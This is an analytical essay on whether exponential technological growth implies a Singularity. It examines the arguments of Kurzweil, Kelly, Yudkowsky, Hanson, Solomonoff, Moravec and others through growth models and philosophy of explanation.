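An exponential curve might still have a special point where its value is finite. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and that the trend would turn explosive soon afterwards. A chart in his book labels the knee on an exponential curve.

In the blog post *singularity is near* (2005), Amit Patel objected that "exponential curves do not have knees." He was ten pages into the book at the time. If you redraw the curve at another scale, the bend moves, but it always appears near the right-hand edge. Patel quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that if you plot the curve again five years later, the apparent knee will have moved forward five years.

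Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and call the knee the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height. The curve needs about 3.3 more doublings to reach the top, so the knee is always about 6.6 years before the chart ends. On a chart that ends in 2000, the knee falls in 1993. On a chart that ends in 2020, it falls in 2013, and the curve looks flat before 2000 because it is below a thousandth of the chart's height. The knee moves with the end date because 2^(t+s) = 2^s × 2^t, so moving along the curve by s has the same effect as changing the vertical scale by a constant factor.

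Patel called exponential curves "scale-free", and a reader, Keith Duggar, corrected him. An exponential has a built-in length of time, such as its doubling time, but no built-in date.

Another reader defended the knee as the point where a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives, at least in the developed world. For example, only researchers, governments and huge corporations had computing devices for most of the twentieth century, until people began buying electronic calculators in the 1970s. This definition is close to Kurzweil's own, since a trend becomes noticeable when it starts to matter to people. But the reader admitted that this sort of knee resists formal definition, which makes it an unreliable basis for prediction. A forecaster would have to know what people do with the technology as well as how fast it is growing.

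### Kelly, Kurzweil and the event horizon

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly applied the same reasoning to the Singularity in an essay called *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his website, The Technium. He argued that if the Singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, it will appear wherever the chart ends. Kelly calls it a "traveling mirage". He later added charts by Philip Winston. In the first, progress appears to turn vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the end.

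Kelly does expect great transitions and compares them to the arrival of language. But he thinks people living through one experience it as continuous and recognize it only afterwards. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a note saying that a technological singularity is an ongoing illusion and will always seem about to happen.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded most of the mathematics. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. He said infinity was irrelevant because his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from inside which light cannot escape. The horizon has finite density but is hard to see past. He repeated the point about infinity in 2024.

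They also argued about a chart in Kurzweil's book that plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present day, where it seemed to show the Singularity happening immediately. Kurzweil called the extension invalid because a forecaster can extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear. This partly supports Kelly's complaint that such a chart always makes the present look singular. But Kelly was wrong to describe the line as exponential growth, which also gives a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

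Kurzweil comes closer to describing a mathematical singularity in the *Epilogue* (2005) to his book. He estimates that the universe can support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. If a future civilization could create and colonize other universes, he suggests, its intelligence could exceed any finite level, which is "exactly what we can say for singularities in mathematical functions." His comparison omits that a function with a singularity passes every finite level before a fixed date, while an exponential needs unlimited time to do so.

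The event horizon is a better metaphor, but a black hole's mass determines where its horizon is, and an exponential curve has nothing comparable. Kurzweil replies to Kelly that smooth growth can still cross a level at which it transforms life. He gives the example of the early internet, then called the Arpanet. When three annual doublings took it from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world, though the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart.

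The example does show that equal percentages can have unequal effects. The first three doublings added 70,000 nodes and the second three added 70 million, and a network becomes far more useful to ordinary people when shops, banks and friends are on it. Kelly's charts do not refute this, because redrawing a chart does not change how many people are online. But a forecaster in the 1980s could not have inferred from the curve alone that millions of nodes would matter more than thousands. The forecaster also needed to know how many people there were and what they would want from a network. Similarly, the size of the lake determines when the lily pads cover it.

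Annual doubling was also unlikely to last long after the internet became important. Seven more doublings from 80 million would have produced over 10 billion nodes, more than one for every person alive. A threshold can therefore come shortly before growth slows, so crossing one is not evidence that explosive growth will continue.

Vinge had met an objection like Kelly's eight years earlier. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Michael Lorrey argues that the singularity is the horizon of a person's vision, always in the future and never reached. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see it as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, too great for the mental flexibility that had let people absorb earlier technologies. His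 reply does not depend on the shape of any curve, because he defines the Singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

### Exponential growth without an explosion

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten made a more general case against a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that exponential growth is ordinary. A bank account that pays 1 percent a year grows exponentially and doubles in about 70 years. Computing is remarkable only for its speed of growth, about 60 percent a year, which over fifty years gave 33 doublings, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. A literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. He added that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially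 over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that population and most measures of human output have done so over the long run.

The next day, in a second post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten asked whether fast exponential growth would amount to an explosion anyway. He wrote that the ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had been a big deal but had not changed the nature of human existence, because turning computing power into things people value has sharply diminishing returns. His example from AI is chess, where Elo ratings are defined so that a player rated 100 points above another can expect to win 64 percent of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially.

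Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Good's machines would keep improving themselves, but there would be no explosion. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know it. He concluded that believers in an intelligence explosion have to show that machine design works differently.

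The argument is sound as far as it goes, since feedback alone does not determine the exponent. But the chess example depends heavily on the choice of scale. A 100-point lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so the same record is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. The explosion depends on how much a better machine contributes to designing the next one, which neither scale measures.

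### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky's series of ever faster AI researchers, which take two years, one year and then six months to double their own speed, is equivalent to the φ = 2 case. If speed starts at 1, then speed after t years is 4/(4 − t), which is 2 after two years, 4 after three, and infinite after four. After twenty doublings, about two minutes of the four years remain, and the researchers have to design, build and switch on the next generation of computers in about one minute.

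Shrinking intervals alone do not produce an infinity. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that twenty years' worth of progress at the year-2000 rate will take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, successive portions of that size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky's intervals halve each time, so their sum is finite.

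In a November 1996 email exchange, Hanson (1996) quoted an early version of the argument, Yudkowsky's claim that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence." Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument.

In September 1998 Hanson returned to the argument in the debate that Finney and colleagues took part in. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and took it to assume that doubling times shrink in proportion to the thinking devoted to the problem. If that meant the thinking of all humanity, it didn't fit the record, because the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times. If it meant only the thinking of hardware researchers, it didn't fit either, because their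 numbers had grown over half a century and doubling times had not shrunk in proportion. Hanson had no figures for this and asked whether anyone did. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. But he thought it was conservative, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson answered in a further email (1998) that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it before anyone could treat it as a lower bound on growth.

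Extending the series shows how far Hanson's objection holds. If each doubling needs r times as much research as the one before, and the researchers are twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. If r is 1, the series adds up to four years, as in Yudkowsky's version. If r is 1.5, it adds up to eight years. If r is 2, every doubling takes two years, so growth is exponential and speed never becomes infinite.

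If the number of researchers multiplied while the doubling time stayed about the same, each doubling took more work than the last, so r is above 1 and four years is too short. But for r to reach 2, research effort would have had to double every time computing power did, which over Felten's 33 doublings would mean ten billion times as many researchers. Judged by the number of people alone, r is well below 2, so the series of doublings still reaches infinity in a finite time, though it takes longer than four years.

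Damien Sullivan, another participant, weakened this conclusion by pointing out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He doubted that they could build current chips without the earlier ones. If the computers' share of the work counts as research effort, then effort has grown much faster than the number of engineers, and r could be close to 2. Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential." Nobody in the debate had a measure of how much of the design work the computers did, which would be needed to resolve this.

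### Two models of machines that do research

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had already turned a similar idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when machines match human researchers and the machines' total capacity equals that of the whole community of computer scientists. From then on, C is the size of the combined community of people and machines, counted so that C starts at 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI:

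dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

The first equation describes money buying more artificial researchers. The second makes the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

The C² term produces a singularity for any positive amount of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), the singularity arrives after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because falling prices matter more than the size of the budget.

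Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past improvements had needed radically new technologies, and for those not yet discovered, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past." He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. But in his equations it is only about ten times its original size fourteen months before the infinity, and it reaches a hundredfold about six weeks before, when the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. His forecast therefore relies on the part of the curve where his warning applies most strongly.

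In the most realistic version of Moravec's 1999 model, humans add knowledge at a steady rate and computers add more in proportion to their speed. While computers are weak, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. As computers take over the research, growth accelerates to a singularity. Seven of the original doubling times before the singularity, the curve is still within 1 percent of a pure exponential. A long record of steady exponential growth is therefore not evidence of a coming singularity, because it fits both this model and a trend that stays exponential forever.

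Moravec started by assuming that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power, but he thought this was "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power, and still found a singularity. For example, if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power grows with the square of knowledge, which is fast enough to produce a singularity. He found no singularity when total power was only proportional to knowledge, which is the assumption in Kurzweil's model.

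Kurzweil discussed these models with Moravec and Vinge. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he says an exponent greater than 1 is "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds".

His appeal to finite matter and energy in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* rules out infinite knowledge, but it also rules out endless exponential growth. A civilization that started with the computing power of one brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and doubled it every year would reach Kurzweil's limit for the universe in about 246 years. Sandberg notes that settling space would not help for long, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time. If an exponential curve can be useful for a while before it meets a limit, so can a curve with an exponent above 1. The choice between them has to rest on the data, and the table above shows how similar the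 curves can look.

### What an infinity in a model means

Some economists consider a theory plausible only if it produces no infinities. Sandberg describes a paper that requires knowledge never to become infinite in finite time and never to start from zero at a definite past date. Exponents above 1 violate the first condition and exponents below 1 violate the second, so only exactly exponential growth meets both. Sandberg objects that a simple model of a complex process doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as the limits of theories that remain excellent elsewhere.

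An infinity in a growth model therefore means that the model stops applying somewhere before that date, but leaves open what happens instead. One contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection, thought that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any small group that tried to break away from the rest of humanity. The physicist Didier Sornette and a colleague, whom Sandberg quotes, hold that singularities never occur in reality but foreshadow an abrupt change of regime.

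Both can be right, depending on how soon something slows the growth. In the earlier example, dx/dt = 0.1x², multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − x/1,000) makes growth stop when x reaches 1,000. x no longer becomes infinite, but around year 10 it still rises from 100 to 900 in about seven weeks. With a ceiling of 3, x takes about sixteen years to rise from 1 to 2.7, which nobody would call a singularity. Early data can reveal a ceiling as low as 3, but not a much higher one. For the first five years, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by little more than 1 percent, although the second eventually levels off ten times as high.

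## Does exponential growth explain technological change or only describe it?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains Moore's law as one manifestation of the exponential growth of technology as a whole. He thinks this cause is deeper than the one proposed by Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who had suggested that the law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Isaac's view would mean that chip makers aim for the next doubling because they all plan around it.

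This answer places one exponential trend inside a wider one, which helps show whether chips are a special case. But it only describes the exponential growth of technology, without explaining why that growth occurs.

### The charge of circularity

Kurzweil's model of computing seems to supply the missing reason. In its simpler form, without rising expenditure, it comes down to one equation:

dx/dt = gx

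In this equation, knowledge (x) grows in proportion to its current level, at a constant rate g. That is exponential growth, so anyone who assumes the equation is already assuming that knowledge grows exponentially.

This can't be the whole objection, since every valid deduction has its conclusion somewhere in its premises. The premises also need support that doesn't depend on the conclusion. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the same equation with a population of animals, where g is the birth rate minus the death rate. There the equation has independent support, because a biologist can count births and deaths, calculate g, and predict how a herd will grow without having seen a graph of its size. Kurzweil has no comparable measurement. His evidence that knowledge grows in proportion to itself is that the model, once he adds rising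 expenditure, matches the history of computing, which is what he set out to explain.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim ran into a similar problem in 1948. They proposed what philosophers now call the covering-law account, on which explaining something means deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances. For example, the laws of motion and the positions of the sun, earth and moon together explain an eclipse. A more general law can explain a narrower one in the same way. But they admitted in a footnote that you can also deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a "law" that just combines them with Boyle's law about gases, and nobody would call that an explanation. They left open how to rule such cases out. Kurzweil's derivation is less trivial, because it includes a claim about tools, but his premises already contain the exponential shape in much the same way.

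This version of the charge is pieced together from the remarks of several critics, none of whom makes it outright. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves came fairly close in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They objected that Kurzweil's laws are assertions that past rates of progress can predict future ones, not physical laws, and that they hold only as long as past trends continue. Their main argument was about software. According to AI Impacts' summary of the article, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought that understanding the brain in enough detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Kurzweil can't answer that just by citing the law of accelerating returns, because the dispute is over whether science will accelerate in this way.

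### Better tools and exact proportion

Kurzweil's argument combines two claims, and the charge of circularity applies only to the second. The first is that better tools help people build better tools. This causal claim could have been false, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on any growth curve. For example, no team of engineers could lay out a modern chip, with its billions of transistors, by hand. Kurzweil assumes the second claim, that the help is exactly proportional to the quality of the tools, so that computers twice as good produce knowledge twice as fast.

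A feedback loop can be real and still have almost no effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier. It started a positive feedback loop in photocopier research, presumably because copier designers could now copy their own papers, but the loop "fizzled out almost instantly". If copying took up 2 percent of an engineer's time, even an infinitely fast copier would make the engineer only about 2 percent more productive, and the next model could add nothing further.

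Computers help with far more of the work of designing computers, so their feedback is much stronger, but how strong is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point in a passage on AI systems that help with AI research: "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." It notes that the loop can break if better AI does not help with the tasks that hold research up, or if more research does not produce better AI.

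In his statement for Edge, Kurzweil gives a separate reason for expecting exponential growth. He writes that "innovation is multiplicative, not additive", because innovators try to improve things by multiples. This argument has some merit, since an engineer who cuts a processor's wasted steps by a tenth gets a larger absolute gain on a fast processor than on a slow one. If each year brings one innovation that raises performance by 10 percent, performance doubles about every seven years. You can check the premise by looking at individual innovations rather than at the overall curve.

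However, under this argument, as in Moravec's model, a fixed number of engineers would produce exponential growth even if their tools never improved. Better tools would make growth faster than exponential. For growth to stay exponential as tools improved, something would have to slow the engineers down by just the right amount, such as the easy improvements running out. We would then need to explain why the two effects balance.

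According to Ord, economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because it requires the exponent in the growth equation to be exactly 1. But he cautions, in Kurzweil's favor, that the case looks so narrow only because economists usually assume that growth depends on some power of the current level, and other equations are possible. Ord considers one in which growth is proportional to A log A, where A is the number of AI researchers. The factor A reflects each researcher's own contribution, and log A reflects the slight benefit each one gets from the work of all the others. After working this out, Ord found that Kurzweil had defended the same equation in a similar way in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec.

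Kurzweil's argument about networks can avoid circularity because each part of the equation stands for something measurable. A study could test, for example, whether researchers in large fields are more productive than researchers in small ones, and by how much. The argument is therefore a candidate explanation, although Kurzweil supports it mainly by showing that the result fits his data and avoids an infinity.

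### One curve, two causes

Even a perfect fit can't show which cause is at work. Imagine two technologies whose performance, x, doubles every ten years. The first improves through feedback alone:

dx/dt = gx

Better tools do all the work, and hiring more researchers makes no difference. The second improves through hiring alone. Each researcher adds the same amount of performance every year, whatever tools are available, but the number of researchers, L, grows exponentially:

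dx/dt = cL, where L = L₀e^(gt)

The solution to the second pair of equations is

x = x₀ + (cL₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If performance starts at cL₀/g, this simplifies to x₀e^(gt), and the two curves are identical. Otherwise, they differ by a constant, which soon becomes too small to notice relative to performance.

A third technology lies between them. Ord describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but with diminishing returns, so a fixed workforce could not keep technology growing exponentially. In Jones's account, better technology also allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that growth drove the exponential rise in technology. In a simple version, each researcher's yearly contribution is proportional to the square root of x, so the workforce needs to double only every twenty years for performance to double every ten.

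Now suppose that the workforce stops growing in year 30 in all three cases.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| Hiring alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 24.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14.5 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

The first technology's performance keeps doubling, the second's improves linearly, and the third's grows roughly with the square of time. A forecaster could not have used the first thirty years of performance data to predict which of these paths a technology would follow.

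The opposite experiment would also distinguish them. If the engineers had to keep using the tools of year 30 while the workforce kept growing, the first technology would follow the straight line and the second would keep doubling. Nobody can hold the tools or workforce of a whole industry constant, but records of how many people worked on a problem can partly replace the experiment.

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation has to tell us how the outcome would change if we intervened on one of its causes and left the others alone. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. The covering-law account has trouble with such cases because barometer readings and storms are regularly connected, so you can deduce one from the other.

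By Woodward's standard, the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his chart of machines explains nothing, because its only input is the calendar year, which nobody can intervene on. His model with rising expenditure comes much closer to meeting the standard, because it predicts what would happen if people changed their spending on computing: doubling it would double the growth rate of computing power. That prediction is probably wrong as it stands, since spending has risen far more than the growth rate has. But a false explanation is easier to repair than a circular one, and a model with a weaker link between spending and progress might fit the data.

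The three imaginary technologies also respond differently when machines replace human researchers. Suppose the number of machine researchers is proportional to x, because better technology makes them cheaper to run. The first technology grows as before, since its growth never depended on researchers. The second had no feedback while people did the work, but now it has the feedback that Kurzweil assumes and grows exponentially without further hiring. Its new doubling time depends on how many machine researchers the technology can support, so it may not be ten years. The third now grows at a rate proportional to x times the square root of x, so it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord makes a similar substitution in Jones's model, where he counts AI labor as computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency.

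Even if hiring more researchers caused all past growth, the Singularity could still happen, because machine researchers could create the feedback that had been missing, with technology speeding up its own progress. But their arrival could also change the rate of growth, so the old doubling time would be an unreliable basis for predicting what comes next.

### What happens to the curve after 2029?

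Yudkowsky noticed this difficulty in Kurzweil's forecasts in June 2002, after an online discussion. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil repeats his forecast that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029, but says that this is not the Singularity, "merely" the means by which technology will continue to grow exponentially. He expects the Singularity only around the mid-2040s, when technology will seem to tear the fabric of human understanding.

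Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how Kurzweil reconciled the two dates. Kurzweil replied that a machine that passes the test won't change history immediately, because people first have to build many more such machines, the machines have to develop into true superintelligences, and nanotechnology has to mature. His answer is sensible about how long a new technology takes to change people's lives. But he treated "continuing exponential growth" as one of the things that will happen in the interval, and didn't mention that superhuman researchers might alter the growth itself.

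A few days later, in a mailing-list post titled *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) described another exchange. At a recent conference he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up the development of technology. By his account, Kurzweil answered, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course." Yudkowsky found this bizarre and concluded that what Kurzweil calls the Singularity is the ordinary progress of technology, which produces superhuman minds but isn't changed by them, except in the ways that earlier inventions changed industry. On Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the power of one human brain and then, about a decade later, the power of a thousand, as if reaching the first level had no effect on the pace of progress.

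In Kurzweil's published formula, the doubling time falls only from eleven months in 2023 to eight in 2045, even though human-level AI is supposed to arrive in between. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 670,000 years of human thinking in eight months. If such machines were doing the research, each doubling would take them hundreds of thousands of years of thought, whereas human engineers had needed about a year. This could happen if the problems became vastly harder or if the machines spent nearly all of their time waiting for factories and experiments. But those are claims about causes, and anyone who infers them from the curve has assumed that the curve will hold.

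Yudkowsky's description is fairer to Kurzweil's formula than to his words. The thousand superhuman scientists in Kurzweil's 2001 essay plainly change the pace of progress. But Kurzweil also treats their self-improvement as a continuation of the existing trend, and he never shows that it would proceed at the same speed as the trend.

Kurzweil's best defence is that the curve has always included help from machines. Engineers replaced slide rules with calculators and then with design software. Each of these tools might have made the curve jump, but growth stayed fairly smooth, probably because the problems became harder as the tools improved. AI could be the next tool in this series, keeping growth on trend when it might otherwise slow down. If so, Kurzweil's remark about Moore's law makes sense, because he expects AI to supply the extra effort that the next doublings will need.

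This defence works well for tools that do part of the job. If software takes over half of an engineer's work, the engineer still does the rest at human speed, so even perfect software can only double the engineer's output. Human thinking has been the slow step throughout the record. An AI that could do all the work would remove that limit, but the record contains no example of this, so earlier tools are weak evidence about the effects of full automation.

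One recent trend provides a partial test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this length at first doubled roughly every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Over two years, the earlier pace would multiply it by about 11 and the later pace by 256. If a trend already included AI's future contribution, it should keep its pace as AI begins to help with the research, but this trend sped up. However, Kurzweil's curve measures the price of computing, not the length of tasks. The faster pace could also have other causes, such as larger budgets or better training methods, so the figures don't show that AI's help was responsible. They do show that a doubling time in AI can change quickly, in the direction that Yudkowsky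 would have expected.

Yudkowsky also reported that whenever he raised the idea of influencing the Singularity, Kurzweil responded with blank incomprehension. If people can make the Singularity happen sooner or go better, then it may come late or go badly if they don't act, and Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil saw any such condition as a weakness in his own argument. This account of private conversations comes from an opponent, but the complaint is closely connected with the problem of explanation. People can use a theory of causes to work out what they could change, whereas a forecast that leaves out causes also leaves out the effects of their decisions.

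### Trends and laws

Kurzweil is less fatalistic than this suggests, since he also describes conditions that would slow or stop technological progress. In the 2001 essay he calls economic competition the primary force behind technology, and says that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop its progress. He supports this with his experience of selling speech-recognition software, where a slightly more intelligent version always sold better, the previous version fetched perhaps a quarter of the price, and nobody wanted the one before that even for free. The three main surviving companies stayed close in quality, while others that fell behind went out of business. In the 2002 discussion, he adds that a totalitarian government in control of technology would slow things down.

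They matter because of the distinction between laws and trends that the philosopher Karl Popper drew in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. Popper argued that people who believed history follows laws of development that would let us predict its course had mistaken trends for laws. A law, such as the law of gravity, applies wherever its conditions are met. A trend is a fact about what happened in a particular place and period. A trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade, because the conditions it depends on can change. Popper accepted that trends exist and that we can explain them, but he thought it was a mistake to treat them as unconditional. His example was Marx's trend toward an ever larger stock of machines and factories, which we would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

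The American historian Henry Adams mistook a growth trend for a law long before Kurzweil did. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams estimated that coal output doubled about every ten years, a rate that would have multiplied it by about 4,000 over the next twelve decades. World output rose only about tenfold in that time. The trend had depended on the spread of steam power and a lack of alternatives to coal, and both conditions ended.

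Kurzweil can reply that coal was a single resource with its own S-curve, and that his law concerns the whole series of technologies. This makes his claim more robust than Adams's but harder to test. He writes that the law applies to "any true evolutionary process". If a process that fails to accelerate doesn't count as truly evolutionary, no evidence could count against the law. He also says that exponential trends existed a thousand years ago but were too flat for anyone to notice. He may be right, since an exponential with a long doubling time does look flat over a lifetime. But unless he states the doubling time in advance, a long period without visible progress fits the law as well as rapid progress does.

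He does state one for the price of computing, so that part of the theory can be refuted. He also has some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on fragile conditions. In the 2002 discussion he says that the technology trends he has collected from the past century continued smoothly through wars, depressions and recessions. If he is right, forecasters should take seriously that these trends persisted through shocks that changed much else.

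But the smoothness of the trend fits poorly with Kurzweil's own account of its causes. If spending and competition drive progress, a depression should slow it. Companies may have kept buying calculating machines in the 1930s because they needed to cut costs, or the data may be too sparse to show a slump, since 49 machines over a century is about five per decade. If economic conditions really didn't affect the trend, that would suggest the economic explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete.

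In a 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Christian Perone applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil, comparing futurists' exponential laws to the laws of historical development that Popper attacked. Perone thinks many of the predictions came close to what happened, but he objects to people presenting them as science. This objection seems too sweeping. A forecast of the price of computing in ten years is about as scientific as a population forecast, as long as the forecaster states the conditions and the likely error. The criticism has more force against a claim that the trend must continue.

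Fisher and Severini argue that Kurzweil makes a claim of this kind. In their reading, the law of accelerating returns began as a reflection on computer hardware and became the purpose of the universe, with the Singularity as humanity's "destiny". Kurzweil does use this language, and his data could not support it. But in the 2001 essay they cite for the word "destiny", he also says that destiny and spiritual quest are observations about the end result, and that his projections come from the dynamics behind the growth of technology. A critic should therefore judge the projections by the dynamics he describes and how much he knows about them.

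Popper also argued that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, because anyone who knew would already have discovered it. This rules out predicting a future invention in detail, but we can still predict that somebody will halve the price of a calculation without knowing how. The argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of what superhuman minds will think of, and Vinge would have agreed that we can't predict that.

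### Kepler's laws and the gas laws

A defender of Kurzweil might answer that scientists can often predict something before they can explain it. Johannes Kepler published his laws of planetary motion in 1609 and 1619, but Isaac Newton didn't derive them from gravity until 1687. Kepler used the laws to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed this from Paris. If astronomers could rely on Kepler's laws for decades before anyone explained them, it seems unfair to reject Kurzweil's curve because nobody has derived it from deeper principles.

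Kepler's laws show that a description can be useful without an explanation, but they were easier to test than Kurzweil's law is. The planets go round the sun repeatedly, so astronomers could check the same law on many orbits. The law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to go round also turned out to hold for the moons of Jupiter. Kurzweil has only one history of computing. He can compare it with other technologies, but they improve at different rates, and his law doesn't predict which technology should have which rate.

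Taken alone, Kepler's laws imply that a comet always returns after the same interval, but the intervals between returns of Halley's comet had varied by more than a year. Astronomers needed a theory of the causes to explain the variation and predict when the comet would next return. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut used Newton's theory to calculate that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it by 618 days. The comet passed closest to the sun in March 1759, about a month before the date he had given. Superhuman AI would be a new influence on technology, as a large planet is on a passing comet. Kurzweil's curve has no term for that influence, and without a theory of what drives progress he can't calculate how far it would shift the dates.

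Kurzweil returned to his comparison with gases in his 2011 reply to Allen and Greaves. He accepted that the law of accelerating returns isn't a basic law of physics, but pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics aren't either, and they're still among the most reliable laws in science. A law about a large system can therefore be useful without being a basic law of physics. The gas laws also don't need a theory of molecules to be useful. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of air in 1662, about two centuries before most physicists accepted that gases consist of moving molecules.

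Boyle, however, could intervene. He trapped air in a bent glass tube, poured in mercury to compress it, and measured how the volume changed. We can therefore use his law to answer a question of Woodward's kind, such as what will happen to the volume if you double the pressure. With a comparable law of technology, we could predict what would happen to the rate of progress if the number of researchers doubled, or if their tools stopped improving. Kurzweil's equation that includes spending has the right form for such a law.

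Boyle's law also had limits that Boyle couldn't have found from his own measurements, which went up to about four atmospheres. At room temperature, carbon dioxide follows the law fairly well at those pressures, but turns into a liquid at somewhat under sixty atmospheres. Later physicists discovered this by compressing the gas further, but nobody can test in advance how technology develops when its researchers are machines that think faster than people.

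## Do milestones in history show accelerating change?

Kurzweil's record of computing covers about a century. For technology as a whole, and for the evolution of life before it, he relies on a set of charts in *The Singularity Is Near*. The best known is "Countdown to Singularity", in which each point is a major event, such as the first multicellular life, the invention of writing or the Industrial Revolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from billions of years to decades.

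### Where the lists came from

Kurzweil took most of the data from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said that the choice could be biased, so he collected twelve lists from other people. These lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, an encyclopedia's history of life, a museum timeline, books on human origins and a list from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis added a thirteenth list of his own, for a total of 302 dates.

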